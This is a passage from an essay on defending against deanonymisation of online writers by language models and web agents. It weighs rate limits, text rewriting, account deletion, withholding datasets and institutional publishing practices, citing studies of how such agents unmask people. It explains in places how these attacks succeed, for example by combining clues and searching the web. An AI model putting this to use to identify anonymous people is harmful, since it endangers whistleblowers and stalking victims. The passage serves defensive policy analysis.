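For privacy attacks, there may be no buffer. OpenAI sold o3 to the public from the start, so stalkers and potential victims learned about it in the same week. There is a buffer only if the developer restricts the model or its safeguards hold, and people can use that time only if they know about the danger. Lermen and colleagues published their work on unmasking partly to give people time to respond while the attack still took some skill.

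Four to seven months is little time, even with a warning. The EU's ban on nudification apps was fast for a law, yet it began to apply about 11 months after the outcry over Grok's images.

Toner's approach also has trouble with harms that cannot be reversed. An employer who learns who wrote an anonymous complaint about him cannot be made to forget it, whereas a bank can refund a customer. Attackers can also save anonymous posts today and wait for a better model to identify who wrote them. Adaptation cannot undo exposure that has already happened or protect old posts that others have copied. That is not a good reason to rely on release controls, because the same posts will be exposed when open models catch up. Adaptation can still protect what people write next and soften the consequences of exposure, for example by protecting whistleblowers from dismissal or helping stalking victims to move.

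### Who pays for privacy defences?

The main defences against privacy attacks put their costs on different people.

| Measure | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|
| Limits on bulk access to user data | Platforms, and the researchers and app developers who rely on the data |
| Rewriting text to remove clues | Writers, and readers who get vaguer posts |
| Saying less and deleting old accounts | The person at risk, who loses contacts and a public record of their work |
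| Withholding datasets | Researchers who would have used them |
| Publishing less about other people | Schools, clubs and other institutions, and people who use public records |

AI companies do not appear in the right-hand column, though their products make many of these measures necessary. A government could change this by taxing the companies to pay for victims' services, but it would have trouble collecting the tax from whoever published an open model that a stalker downloaded for free.

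### Limits on bulk access

Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how quickly programs can collect user data, detect scraping (the automated copying of web pages) and restrict bulk exports. They did not measure how much these steps would help.

If a platform lets each account view 1,000 profiles a day, an attacker with one account would need 89 days to copy the 89,000 Hacker News profiles in Lermen and colleagues' test. With 100 fake accounts, the attacker would need less than a day, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the platform detects fake accounts.

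Limits on bulk copying would do little to protect someone targeted by a single attacker. Lermen and colleagues' web agent identified two thirds of its Hacker News targets by searching the web, without copying the whole site.

Restricting access to data can also affect legitimate users. In 2023 Reddit began charging for heavy use of its data, mainly for commercial reasons. Several popular apps closed, thousands of forums shut temporarily in protest, and researchers lost access to a widely used archive. Copies of older posts stayed in circulation.

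### Rewriting text

Ordinary anonymization tools look for names, addresses and other obvious identifiers, but leave clues that identify someone only when combined. Staab and colleagues found that GPT-4 could still work out where many Reddit users lived after a commercial Microsoft tool had removed every location it detected. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin et al., 2025) found that the same tool failed to protect 74% of the information in a set of medical texts.

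Staab and colleagues later developed a better method, in which one model guesses personal details from a text and another rewrites the parts that revealed them. The two repeat this until the guesses fail. For example, a complaint about a "hook turn", a phrase that points to Melbourne, might become a complaint about a slow junction. The method protected people better than commercial tools did and kept the text readable. But such methods still leave some clues, as Lermen and colleagues note, and a stronger model might notice something that the guessing model missed.

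Careful editing can make it harder for models to identify people from text. Lermen and colleagues cite a study by Nyffenegger and colleagues in which models often identified people from Wikipedia text with the names removed, but even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymized court decisions. An agent that could search the web might do better.

Heavy editing defeats the purpose of most online writing. A nurse who asks other nurses for advice about a difficult ward has to describe the ward, and the details they need to advise her may also identify her.

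### Saying less and deleting old accounts

Each clue in a person's posts reduces the number of people who could have written them. Suppose 1% of a country's 60 million people live in the writer's city, 1% of those are nurses, and one in 1,000 of those nurses plays the bassoon. That leaves 600,000 people, then 6,000, then six. If the writer never mentions the bassoon, an attacker still has 6,000 candidates.

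Lermen and colleagues' test on Reddit users who discussed films supports this advice. Their system matched a far smaller share of the people who had mentioned only one film than of those who had mentioned many, so keeping separate accounts for separate subjects should help. Starting a new account and discussing the same things probably won't help, because the system also matched most users' later posts to their posts from at least a year earlier.

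Deleting an old account is more promising than planting false clues, which barely affected Paleka and colleagues' agent. But deletion does not remove copies in web archives, screenshots or datasets, and a model may retain posts from its training data. Deletion is most useful for people who have not yet attracted anyone's attention, because an existing stalker may already have saved what he needs.

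Deletion can also harm people's careers and social lives. Programmers find jobs through public code, and academics are expected to have web pages. A woman hiding from a former partner may have to give up both her work history and her online friends.

### Withholding datasets

Organisations that publish data about people have traditionally relied on k-anonymity and differential privacy to protect them. Under k-anonymity, each record must match at least k − 1 others in the columns that could identify someone, such as age and postcode. Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that including or leaving out any one person makes little difference to the result.

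Both were designed for structured databases. An interview transcript has no fixed set of identifying columns, and almost any sentence in it could be a clue. Lermen and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found only one generally effective protection for "anonymized" tables, which was not to publish the data. They think unstructured text needs similar reconsideration.

Before releasing data, a publisher could at least try to identify the people in it. At the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid, testing all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews would have cost between $1,250 and $5,000. A good result would not guarantee safety, because models improve and the people in the data keep publishing things about themselves. Keeping the data on a secure server and giving only approved researchers access would be safer, since the publisher could withdraw access later.

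The drawback is slower research that outsiders find harder to check. Lermen and colleagues accepted this drawback when they withheld their code and data, which makes their results harder to reproduce.

### When friends and institutions publish

Paleka and colleagues point out that the traces an agent can combine include content shared by friends and relatives. Suppose that 30 people know which town a woman has moved to, and that each has an independent 5% chance of mentioning it online. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If she persuades half of them never to mention it, the chance is still about 54%.

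Websites can also expose their users by accident. Lermen and colleagues describe how other researchers used a weakness in the way an anonymous economics forum generated usernames to recover the IP addresses behind 66% of the posts. An IP address can reveal roughly where someone connected to the internet, and users could not have prevented this exposure by writing more carefully.

Schools, running clubs and employers publish names out of habit, and could often stop without much difficulty. A club could remove its race results after a month, for example, or let members enter under initials. Public registers are harder to restrict. A register of company directors can lead a stalker to someone's home, but it also helps journalists find out who owns a business. A register can show directors' names to everyone and give their home addresses only to officials, though this doesn't protect anyone whose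 address is already in an old copy.
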